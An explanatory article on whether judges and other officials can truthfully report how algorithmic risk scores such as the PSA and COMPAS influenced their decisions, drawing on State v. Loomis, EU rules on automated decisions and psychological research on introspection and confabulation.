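# Can decision-makers report how a risk score influenced their decisions?

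## What does it mean for a risk score to influence a decision?

A risk score is a number or category, produced by a statistical tool, that estimates how likely a person is to do something such as commit another offence or miss a court date. In the United States, judges see these scores when setting bail and sentencing, as do parole boards when making their decisions, and some child welfare agencies score children for their risk of abuse or neglect. Courts use pretrial tools statewide in eleven states and in 228 counties elsewhere, according to Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024). In these settings the score is advisory, and an official makes the decision. Defendants, families, appeal courts and the public may then ask the official what part the score played, and even an honest answer may be wrong. Whether anyone should trust the answer depends first on what is meant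 by influence.

### How a score reaches the judge

Most of the tools are simpler than the word "algorithm" suggests. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on courts, found that most rest on older statistical methods and few on machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which judges see at bail hearings, is a fair example. It uses nine facts about a person, including age at arrest, any other pending charge, past convictions and missed hearings. *How the PSA Works*, from APPR, an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, explains that each fact carries points, which are added up separately for three outcomes: missing court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. The first two totals become scores from 1 to 6, and the third becomes a "violence flag", which is either present or absent.

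A score of 4 does not tell a judge what to do, so each jurisdiction adds a second layer. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* describes a grid, which local officials draw up, that matches each pair of scores to a presumptive level of release, from no added conditions up to regular check-ins or electronic monitoring. Practice varies here. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tells jurisdictions to keep detention and money bail out of the grid altogether, and to express scores as a likelihood of success. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a fixed formula combined the scores with other information and returned a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, as *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes. (A signature bond is a signed promise to come back, with no money down.)

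The judge may receive both an estimate and a suggested course of action, and either could influence the decision. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others, and found that lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Someone who asks a judge about "the score" may be asking about the recommendation printed beside it. The judge also has little time to tell the two apart. Court staff told Esthappan that a bail hearing usually takes about five minutes, and one judge said the reports arrived as the clerk called the case.

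The best-known tool used at sentencing is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Equivant. It gives one score for general reoffending and another for violent reoffending. Equivant names the inputs but keeps the formula secret, which was one of the complaints in *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 Wisconsin case in which the court upheld the tool's use.

### Influence as a difference

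The influence of a score on a decision is the difference it made, compared with what the same person would have decided without it. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, put this in symbols. Let $D_i$ be 1 if the judge detains the person in case $i$ and 0 if the judge releases them. Write $D_i(1)$ for the decision the judge would make with the score and $D_i(0)$ for the decision without it. The influence in that case is

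$$D_i(1) - D_i(0).$$

A result of 1 means the judge jailed someone they would have released without the score, −1 means the reverse, and 0 means the score made no difference. Nobody ever observes both terms for the same case, because the judge either had the score or did not.

The average effect of a score is easier to measure. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues arranged for the judge to receive a PSA printout only when the case number was even. In the first year's data, the judge ordered a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the printout and in 705 of 948 cases with it, so the printout had almost no effect on average. That could be because it changed no decisions, or because it made some harsher and others milder. The researchers saw hints that the printout led to somewhat more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom they classed as risky.

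The same trial shows why agreement between a score and a decision is poor evidence of influence. People with higher PSA scores got harsher decisions in both groups, including the group in which the judge had no printout, presumably because the judge considered some of the same facts used to calculate the scores. The trial also shows why "without it" needs to be defined. The Dane County printout listed the person's age and criminal history as well as the scores, so the trial tested the effect of the whole printout rather than the scores alone.

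Influence in one case is also different from weight, which is how strongly a factor moves a person's decisions across many cases. Suppose a judge adds up points, detains anyone who reaches ten, and always adds two when the risk score is high. If the charge and record already come to nine, the high score leads to detention. If they come to five or twelve, it doesn't change the decision, although its weight is still two points. Weights can also change over time, so a judge's honest account of how much a score counts may be out of date. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) summarises research finding that judges in Virginia at first changed their sentencing in response to a risk tool and later relied on it less.

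### Five ways a score can act

In an invented case, police have arrested Owen, who is 21, for breaking into a garage. He has a shoplifting charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and a hearing he missed last year. He lives with his aunt and works in a warehouse. The judge has a printout of his PSA scores, which are 5 out of 6 for a new arrest and 4 out of 6 for missing court. Without it, she would put his chance of a new arrest at 25%. She holds people only when she thinks that chance is above 30%, because she thinks a lower risk doesn't justify the loss of liberty and of a job. She would therefore have released him on a signature bond. After seeing the printout, she instead sets cash bail that he cannot pay.

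The simplest explanation is that she took the score as one factor among others. She thinks the tool is reasonably good, so she treats the 5 as evidence and revises her estimate to 35%, while her 30% bar doesn't change. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, divide a decision like hers into two stages, predicting the risk and balancing it against other considerations. Policymakers who favour risk tools generally assume that a score affects only the prediction.

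Anchoring also affects the prediction, but it does so whether or not the number is good evidence. An anchor is a number that, seen first, pulls a later estimate towards it, and experiments have found this effect among professional judges. Suppose the clerk tells Owen's judge that the 5 came from another man's file. She sets the score aside and thinks again, but it still pulls her estimate up to 32%, and she jails Owen. If she had never seen the score, she would have estimated 25% and released him, so the score caused his detention even though it was worthless as evidence about him.

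A score can also change how much weight a judge gives to risk without changing her estimate of it. She still thinks the risk is 25%, but after seeing two risk numbers she gives a possible new arrest more weight than the warehouse job, and even a one-in-five chance now seems too high. In an experiment with 2,140 laypeople, Green and Chen compared how participants turned the risk they perceived into decisions, with and without a risk assessment. In a simulated bail task, the assessment made people respond more sharply to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In a task about government home-improvement loans, it made them more cautious at every level of risk and cut the aid they granted by 8.3%. The participants were not judges and nobody went to jail, so the effects may differ in size in a courtroom. Still, the result matters for self-report, because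 a judge affected in this way could truthfully say that the score had not changed her view of how risky Owen was.

The score may also change how a judge reads the rest of the file. One judge told Esthappan what he does when he sees a high score: "then I'm going to be looking for why". He wanted to check whether he agreed with the recommendation, which is sensible, and such a search can lead a judge to discount the score. But the search starts from the score, and that can affect what the judge sees. Owen's judge might have put his missed hearing down to a muddle over dates, but after seeing a high score she may read it as a habit, and the room at his aunt's as an unstable address. She will later sincerely name the missed hearing and the address as her reasons, though part of the score's influence on her decision came through how she read them.

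For the last possibility, suppose instead that the judge had decided to hold Owen before she looked at the printout, because of a run of burglaries in the area, and she cites the 5 because it sounds better. A judge described something similar to Esthappan, but for lenient decisions, saying of the score that "sometimes we'll use it as a justification" for a decision a victim opposes. If Owen's judge would have held him anyway, the score had no influence, however prominently it features in her remarks, but it did have some if she would have lacked the nerve without it. Albright interprets the effect of lenient recommendations in much the same way, as reducing the damage that a visible mistake would do to a judge's reputation. A score used to justify a decision can therefore also help cause it, when the person was only inclined towards that decision beforehand.

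These routes can run together, and the order against Owen looks the same whichever of them led to it.

### What an official's statement would have to be true of

The weakest claim Owen's judge could later make about the score is "I saw it". This is true if the printout reached her and she read it, and other people can largely check it from the file and the hearing. It is consistent with all the possibilities above.

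If she says "I gave it this much weight," her claim is true if changing the score, with everything else in the file held fixed, would shift her decisions by about the amount she states. That depends on how she decides over a series of cases, so Owen's case alone cannot establish it. She may instead mean only that the score felt important or minor as she read it, which could be accurate even if the claim about her decisions is false.

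"I would have decided the same without it" is a counterfactual claim, true if $D_i(1)$ and $D_i(0)$ are equal for Owen. She saw the printout that morning, so she has to work out what she would have done without it. If the score affected how she read the file, she has to work this out without being able to read the file fresh.

"These reasons justify the decision" is a different kind of claim. It is true if the facts the judge cites are correct and the law treats them as sufficient for the order she made. An appeal court can judge this from the record, and would reach the same answer whether she had relied on those reasons, on the score or on her mood.

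"Because" can introduce either a cause or a justification. A judge who says "I set bail because he missed a hearing" may be reporting what caused her decision, or she may be giving a reason that supports it, whether or not that reason caused it. If a high risk score frightened her into setting bail and she says so, her causal report is true but her justification is poor. If she cites the missed hearing instead, she may have given a sound justification, but her causal report is false if the hearing played no part in her decision.

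A score can also cause a decision that would have been the same without it. Suppose the prosecutor had also asked for bail, and the judge would have granted the request if there had been no score. She barely listened to the prosecutor and acted on the score. The score produced her decision, but she would have made the same one without it, so its influence was zero if influence is measured as the difference the score made. An official asked "did the score affect you?" could defend either answer, so the person asking has good reason to specify whether they mean what produced the decision or whether it would have been different without the score.

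### A factor the judge cannot see

A score's influence on a decision also depends partly on its formula, which a judge cannot learn by examining her own thinking. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) discuss the example of age in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises a risk score. Courts also commonly consider young people less blameworthy, so youth can be a reason for leniency at sentencing.

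Stevenson and Slobogin measured how much of the variation in COMPAS violence scores each known factor could explain, using data on 4,020 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Age alone explained 57%. The current charge and the whole criminal record, juvenile and adult, together explained about 20%. On average, eighteen-year-olds scored twice as high as forty-year-olds. Some of this difference may be due to things that go with being young, such as having no job, which the data did not include, but Stevenson and Slobogin point out that young defendants get higher scores either way. Age mattered less in the score for general reoffending, where it explained 27% of the variation.

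Stevenson and Slobogin illustrate the consequence with two imaginary defendants. James is eighteen and charged with possessing marijuana, with a similar charge pending and one missed court date. Carl is forty and charged with aggravated assault, with convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. The two could well receive the same violence score, Carl largely because of what he has done and James largely because of his age. A judge who sees only "high risk" may read it as a comment on character and blame James more, even though he received the label because of his youth. Stevenson and Slobogin base this claim about blame on court opinions and legal scholarship that tie dangerousness to character. They did not test how judges read the label, but their point about how the scores are calculated does not depend on that.

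With perfect introspection, James's judge could report exactly how far the score moved her and that she had treated his youth as a reason for leniency. She still would not know that his youth had also increased the sentence by raising his score, because the formula had counted it before the score reached her. Stevenson and Slobogin propose printing the three most influential factors beside each score. They argue that a list of inputs alone would not be enough, because a judge who sees age among many other items may conclude that it hardly matters. Judges may not know even the basics of their tools. In a survey Stevenson and Slobogin cite of judges in Virginia, whose sentencing tools also count youth heavily, only 29% said they were "very familiar" with the tool they used. Owen's judge is better placed because his age and record are printed next to the scores, but she would still have to look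 up the points to know how much of the 5 comes from his being 21.

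## What are decision-makers required to say about a score?

A judge may have to explain the use of a risk score to an appeal court, and an agency may have to explain it to the person it scored. The kind of explanation required varies. In the best-known American ruling, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted a trial judge's statement about what he would have done without a score, and told other judges to give reasons that would support their sentences without one. European rules require organisations to explain how they produced a score and, under more recent rules, what part it played when a person made the final decision.

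### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had only driven it afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution agreed to dismiss the other charges but have them "read in", which allows a judge to consider them at sentencing. Scott Horne, the trial judge, warned Loomis that he would treat the shooting charges as a serious aggravating factor. The two convictions carried a maximum of seventeen and a half years.

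Horne ordered a presentence report, which gives a judge background on the defendant. It came with a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high risk on all three scales, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report warned that these scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor still urged Horne to consider them in choosing the sentence.

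At the hearing, Horne told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community. He said he ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime and because Loomis's history, his record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" suggested an extremely high risk of reoffending. He imposed consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five years of supervision after release. On its face, his explanation is a causal report that includes the score as one of several causes, but he did not say how much each one counted.

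Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he could not check its secret formula, the score came from data about groups, and it took account of his sex. David Thompson, an expert witness for the defence, testified that COMPAS was not meant for decisions about imprisonment. He said Horne could not know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

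Horne denied the request. He now said that he had used COMPAS to corroborate what the other factors already showed, and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" if the presentence report had never mentioned it. This counterfactual claim implies that the score had no influence on the sentence.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence, with no justice dissenting. It wrote that Horne had referred to the score but "essentially gave it little or no weight". As evidence, it cited his later statement and the transcript of the original hearing, where he had also discussed the offence, Loomis's character and the protection of the public.

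The court's decision about Loomis's own sentence depends on what Horne said, although its general rule, that judges may consider COMPAS within limits, is a point of law and does not. The justices had just drawn up a list of cautions that judges must receive with a COMPAS score, including that nobody had yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, and Horne had not received it. They acknowledged that the cautions exist partly to stop judges from giving the scores undue weight, but responded by repeating that Horne would have imposed the same sentence without the score. On that point, the court rejected Loomis's appeal by relying on the challenged judge's own claim about what would have happened at a hypothetical hearing.

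The finding of "little or no weight" also goes further than the claim it rests on, that the outcome would have been the same without the score. A score can carry real weight without changing the outcome, and Horne's statement that the score "reinforced" his assessment would fit such a case.

Horne's claim was also strong, because it covered the length of the sentence as well as the choice of prison. Loomis's record might have ruled out probation by itself, but a factor too weak to send anyone to prison could still add some months to a sentence. "Exactly the same" is true only if the score affected neither the choice of prison nor the length of the term. Horne did sentence in whole years, however, so rounding could have removed a small effect.

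### Why an appeal court might believe the judge

Horne's claim was plausible given the facts of the case. The COMPAS form recorded twelve earlier arrests, at least five returns to custody while on parole, and four new charges or arrests while on probation. With that history and the read-in shooting charges, Loomis was a poor candidate for probation even without the score. The justices also cited a guide by Northpointe, the company now called Equivant, which describes the scores as resting largely on criminal history. If that is right, Horne learned little from the score that he could not read elsewhere in the file. The description is less clearly right for the violence scale, where age counts for more, as Stevenson and Slobogin found.

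The judge had also named the other factors at the original hearing, before anyone objected to the score. He had no appeal to worry about then, so those remarks give his later account some support. But he named the score at that hearing too, so the transcript supports both his claim that other factors mattered and Loomis's complaint that the score did.

Loomis's lawyer made the court's task easier by acknowledging at oral argument that he would not be challenging the sentence if Horne had never referred to COMPAS. This conceded that the other factors could justify the sentence, but not that they produced it. Loomis argued that considering the score was an error whatever else supported the sentence, so he had little left to argue once the court had decided that judges may consider scores.

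The rules of appeal also favoured the judge. In Wisconsin, a defendant who says that a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Loomis could not show what sentence Horne would have passed without the score, because no evidence of it existed. An appeal court also checks that the judge explained his reasoning, used facts in the record and applied the right law, rather than sentencing the defendant afresh. Sending the case back to a judge who had already said he would do the same again would probably have achieved little.

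These are respectable grounds for leaving the sentence alone, and Horne may well have been right. But they mostly show that the sentence was defensible and that Loomis could not prove otherwise. The opinion does not discuss whether a judge can know what he would have done without the score. Horne had seen three high bars before he passed sentence, and had to imagine the file without them. He could have made the same statement whether he had worked this out correctly or was sincerely mistaken, and because Loomis bore the burden of proof, the sentence would have stood either way.

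The court treated Loomis's complaint about sex similarly. It held that he had not shown that Horne "actually relied on gender", and pointed to the reasons Horne had given. Those reasons could not have settled the matter, because a factor can affect a sentence through the formula without the judge considering it, as youth can when it raises a score. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought the tool might treat it as a cause of crime, while the state said that it only compared men with men and women with women. The court also argued that taking account of sex makes the scores more accurate, which is a better answer because it does not depend on what Horne was thinking.

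### What Wisconsin asks of its judges

Under *Loomis*, a judge may consider a COMPAS score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk person from prison, whether supervision in the community would be safe, and what conditions to set for that supervision. The judge may not use the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether community supervision would be safe and effective.

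The court did not define "determinative". If it means that the judge considers nothing but the score, the limit forbids something that few judges would do. If it means that the decision would have gone the other way without the score, the limit conflicts with the permission to consider the score, because any factor with weight will change the decision in some close cases. For example, if a judge detains anyone who reaches ten points and adds two for a high score, the score decides every case in which the other factors total eight or nine. To obey the limit under the second reading, she would have to work out what she would have decided without the score in each case, and reverse her decision whenever the score had changed it.

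The justices seem to have applied a different test, asking whether enough reasons remain without the score. They found that the score was not determinative for Loomis because Horne had explained that independent factors supported his decision. A reader can apply this test without knowing what the judge was thinking.

The main duty that the court laid down fits this approach. A judge who considers a COMPAS score must explain which other factors "independently support the sentence imposed". This duty applies whether or not the judge agrees with the score, unlike rules that require reasons only when an official overrides a tool. The reasons must justify the sentence, and an appeal court can check them against the file. If a similar rule covered bail, Owen's judge could truthfully cite his pending charge and his missed hearing, whether the score of 5 had changed her mind or she had decided to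 hold him before she saw it.

So the duty protects defendants against a sentence that only the score supports. It protects them much less in borderline cases, because the same facts can often support a range of sentences. If the record would justify either four years or six, a judge who chose six rather than four because of the score can still cite independent support for six.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but wrote separately because the majority had used "consider" and "rely" as if they meant the same thing. She said that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. She used definitions from a 1974 dictionary, in which considering something means observing, contemplating or weighing it, and relying on something means being dependent on it or placing full confidence in it.

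A judge who tells an appeal court "I considered the score but did not rely on it" is making a claim about her own reasoning, and its meaning varies with the definition of "rely". If relying means depending, she is saying that she would have passed the same sentence without the score, which is Horne's counterfactual claim. If it means placing full confidence in the score, she is describing her attitude, which can be a poor guide to the score's effect, as it was when Owen's judge set aside a score from another man's file. Roggensack's distinction between considering and relying is sensible advice about how to treat a score, but anyone else who applies it as a test has to draw heavily on the judge's own account.

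Roggensack also restated a rule from a 1984 Wisconsin case that a sentencing judge must say which factors he considered "and how they affected the sentence". Read literally, the rule requires judges to report the causal effect of every factor, including the score, and it is the closest the three opinions come to requiring judges to disclose influence. But Roggensack did not apply it literally, since Horne had never said how much the score or anything else added to the sentence. She was satisfied because he had gone through the main sentencing factors and explained how the facts "warranted" the sentence, which is a justification rather than a report of causal effect.

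Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but wanted judges to say more about the tool itself. She wrote that a judge who considers a risk assessment should set out on the record its strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the person being sentenced. She noted that the research on COMPAS was mixed. Zhang and colleagues had found that a model with four facts about a person (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) did as well as COMPAS, while Lansing, who evaluated COMPAS for New York State, had judged its accuracy satisfactory, at 71%. Abrahamson thought judges should show that they were aware of such disagreements.

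This kind of statement is easier to check than a judge's account of her own thinking, because anyone can compare it with the research. It does not reveal how the score affected the sentence, though a judge who has to write that COMPAS lacks a Wisconsin validation study may give the score less weight. A trial judge would also have struggled to learn enough about COMPAS to write the evaluation Abrahamson wanted. She reported that the justices, who had more time and more help, had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and that "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered to file a brief explaining its tool, but the court refused it over her objection. Abrahamson made her proposal in a concurring opinion, so it did not bind anyone.

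### When a score counts as the decision

European Union law focuses instead on whether a human made the decision at all. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person consents. A separate directive, rather than the GDPR, governs the work of police and criminal courts in dealing with offences. The leading cases on Article 22 concern credit.

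SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score for how likely a person is to repay. A man who was refused credit because of his score wanted to know how the agency had arrived at it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument, described in National Law Review's *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition Automated Decision Making Applies Credit Scoring*, that scoring is not a decision because any harm to the customer comes from the independent decision of whoever uses the score.

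The Court was worried about a gap in the law. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes its reasoning that, if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the score would be only a preparatory step and the customer would lose the protection of Article 22. The bank could say that a human had decided, while the agency could claim only to have calculated the score.

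"Draws strongly" describes how much weight a lender gives to scores in general. As evidence of this, the Court noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and it did not look to a loan officer's account of one refusal. Agreement with a score is weak evidence of influence, as in Dane County, because a bank that looked closely at income and debts might have refused many of the same people without SCHUFA's score. But the pattern comes from many decisions, and nobody has to remember or imagine anything to report it.

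The ruling also gives organisations a reason to play down a score's influence, even though they are best placed to describe it. If a bank admits that its staff nearly always follow the score, the score counts as a regulated decision, but it may not if the bank says that they weigh it among other things. A Wisconsin judge, who is also best placed to describe the score's influence, has a similar reason to play it down, because saying that the score decided the sentence would invite an appeal.

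Once a decision counts as automated, the customer can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under the GDPR. The CJEU explained what this means in a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated assessment had led a mobile phone company to refuse a customer a contract because of poor credit. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand the decision and challenge it. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the central requirement to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. The company does not have to hand over the algorithm itself.

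The word "actually" makes this a demand for a causal report, and a stricter one than any in *Loomis*. But the report is about a calculation, so someone with access to the formula can catch a false explanation by rerunning the calculation with a different income or address and seeing what changes. The right would have resolved much of Loomis's complaint about secrecy, since the Wisconsin court let him check the answers to 21 questions on his COMPAS form but not how the tool had combined them. He still would not have learned what Horne did with the result.

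### Explaining the part a system played

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to that. Article 86, headed *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They may then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's "role" in the decision-making procedure and of the decision's main elements. The wording does not require the decision to be fully automated, so the right can cover cases in which an official saw a score and then made the decision herself.

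It covers the systems listed in Annex III to the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. The list includes uses in law enforcement, the administration of justice and access to essential services. Simple tools might not be covered, because the Act defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer how to produce its outputs, and it is debatable whether a fixed points tally like the PSA has that capacity.

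How much an official would have to disclose depends on what "role" means. An agency could say that its software produced a score of 5 and that a caseworker considered it alongside the interview and the file. This describes the score's role in the procedure, but it would be true whether the score changed her decision, affected how she interpreted the interview or made no difference. On a more demanding interpretation, the agency would have to say what effect, if any, the score had in this person's case, which would require causal and counterfactual claims. The wording somewhat favours the easier interpretation, since it refers to the system's role in the procedure separately from the elements of the decision. The purpose of the right supports the more demanding one, because a stock paragraph is of little use to the person who receives it.

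The explanation also doesn't have to come from the person who made the decision. The duty falls on the "deployer", the organisation or individual that uses the system. A court or welfare agency could have its lawyers write the explanation from the official procedure, without asking the caseworker what she remembered. That would avoid the risk that she is wrong about her own reasoning, but only because the explanation would omit her reasoning.

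Influence also matters earlier, when a provider decides whether its system is high-risk under the Act. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) exempts listed systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, a system must have a limited task, such as a narrow procedural one or preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider judges this itself, based on what the system is for, before any official has used it. A tool that scores individuals for reoffending could not qualify, because the Act always treats listed systems that profile people as high-risk.

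It is unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation as of December 2026. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, with a new date of 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The amendment does not mention Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* argues that duties the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates, which would mean the right has applied since August.

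Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, but the article that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. An agency that received a request today could argue that no system on the list is yet high-risk in law. The requester could reply that the legislators chose which provisions to delay and did not delay Article 86. The amended Act does not resolve this dispute.

If a system is already in use when the postponed rules begin, the Act will apply to its operators only after its design changes significantly. However, those who provide or use systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A court that keeps an existing risk tool might therefore not have to explain the tool's role in its decisions until then.

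The GDPR duties apply now, regardless of these dates. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate bill, which was still before the European Parliament in August 2026, according to Kowalski. usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that agreement on the remaining proposals is expected in the first half of 2027.

### Asking for records

People can learn some of what they want to know about a score's influence from sources other than the official. In 2019 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, academic laboratories and civil society groups, published ten requirements that it thought American jurisdictions should address before making further use of risk tools. Its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* calls the requirements largely unfulfilled.

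One requirement is an audit trail. Courts should record the information about each person that went into the score, in a form that nobody can alter later, and make it available to defendants, their lawyers and judges. An auditor could then repeat the calculation. The Partnership was concerned about both honest mistakes and manipulation, because staff who fill in a questionnaire about an arrested person can skew the answers to get the score they want. It also wanted governments to stop using tools whose makers claim trade secrecy, which would have ruled out COMPAS as Wisconsin used it. An auditor could use this record to prove that a score was wrong, but not that a judge paid attention to it.

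The Partnership also asked courts to collect and analyse data on individual judges' decisions before and after a tool is introduced. If Owen's judge set cash bail in 30% of cases one year and in 40% the next, after she began to receive PSA scores, that would be some evidence that the scores had made her stricter. But a change in the law or in the mix of cases could produce the same rise, and Owen could not learn from the figures whether he was one of the people affected. Still, an outsider could compare the figures with the judge's own account of how she uses the scores, a comparison Loomis could not make.

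Under the Partnership's requirements on transparency and accountability, judges do not have to say how they used a score. The requirements apply to the courts and governments that adopt the tools, and few of these seem to have been ready to meet them. When some of the Partnership's members tried to assess California's law on pretrial risk assessment, they could not find adequate data even on the people the state was holding before trial.

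## Why might people not know what influenced them?

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted Scott Horne's account of what he would have done without a COMPAS score. Psychologists have tested this kind of self-knowledge for decades. They usually change one thing in a situation for some people but not others, compare the two groups' choices, and then ask people what influenced them. Many people sincerely give a wrong answer.

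### Explanations that an outsider could have given

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the best-known statement of the problem. In one of its experiments, presented to passersby as a consumer survey, 52 people said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because they waited to choose until they had seen every pair. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

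Nisbett and Wilson think that people who explain a judgement may have no access to the process that produced it, so they look for a plausible cause instead. For example, a stocking's knit is a plausible reason for liking it, but its place on a table isn't. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may just know that people enjoy parties for this reason, and have checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there. Such theories are often right, and so are the explanations based on them, but an outsider who holds the same theories should be right equally often.

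Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested that prediction by having women read a long file about a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five factors: whether the applicant was described as attractive, whether she had a superb academic record, whether she spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, and said how each factor had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw a file, answered general questions such as how a person's good looks would affect how much they liked her.

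For intelligence, the readers' reports closely matched the true effects of the details, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), and the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' reports matched the true effects poorly, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and the outsiders did about as badly. Yet the two groups agreed with each other on all four ratings, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99, which suggests that both were using the same theories.

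Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation. Suppose Owen's judge correctly says that his pending charge counted against him. Anyone who knows how bail works could have guessed that, so her report doesn't show that she observed the charge's influence in her own thinking.

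### What the averages leave open

The job-applicant experiment is weaker evidence than those figures suggest. Each correlation is calculated from only five pairs of numbers, one pair for each detail, so a result like −0.31 could easily occur even if the readers were fairly accurate. In 1978 the psychologists Smith and Miller reanalysed the data, argued that the original statistical tests were inappropriate, and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and proposed studying under what conditions people have access to those processes.

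*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) describes a confound in the comparison with outsiders. If a reader can tell what moved her and an outsider guesses well, their answers will match, so the results for intelligence can't show whether the readers were introspecting or guessing. Shared mistakes are better evidence of shared theories, since a person with real access has no reason to make the outsider's errors. The 1981 paper also argues that participants may have been responding to cues about which answer the experimenter wanted. Nisbett and Wilson similarly admit that people in the stocking study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

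An experiment can also show that some people in a group are wrong about what influenced them without showing which ones. In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Eight such pairs doubled the average share of students who gave the expected answers (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide". However, since 10% gave the expected answer without having seen the pair, about half of those who gave it after seeing the pair would probably have done so anyway, and some of them may have explained their answers correctly.

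When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, around a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them. But these reports didn't match the real effects. For some words, nobody reported an influence, and for others, more than twice as many students reported one as had probably been influenced.

So the early experiments do not establish that people have no access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would have an effect were no better than the participants'. The experiments still support the narrower conclusion that people readily explain their choices without mentioning something that had a large effect on the group, and that nothing in the explanation reveals the omission.

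### Defending a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when individuals give false reasons. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and sometimes asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

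Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when every later sign of suspicion was counted. Swaps were no easier to notice when the two faces looked less alike. Most people took the wrong photograph and explained why they had preferred it. Some praised features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde, so those features could not have been the reason for their choice. Sincerely giving a false account of why one did something is called confabulation.

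Independent raters who did not know which reports followed a swap found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between those reports and the others. Some participants gave reasons that fitted the face they had originally chosen, so their reports did sometimes reflect the real choice. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would notice such a swap.

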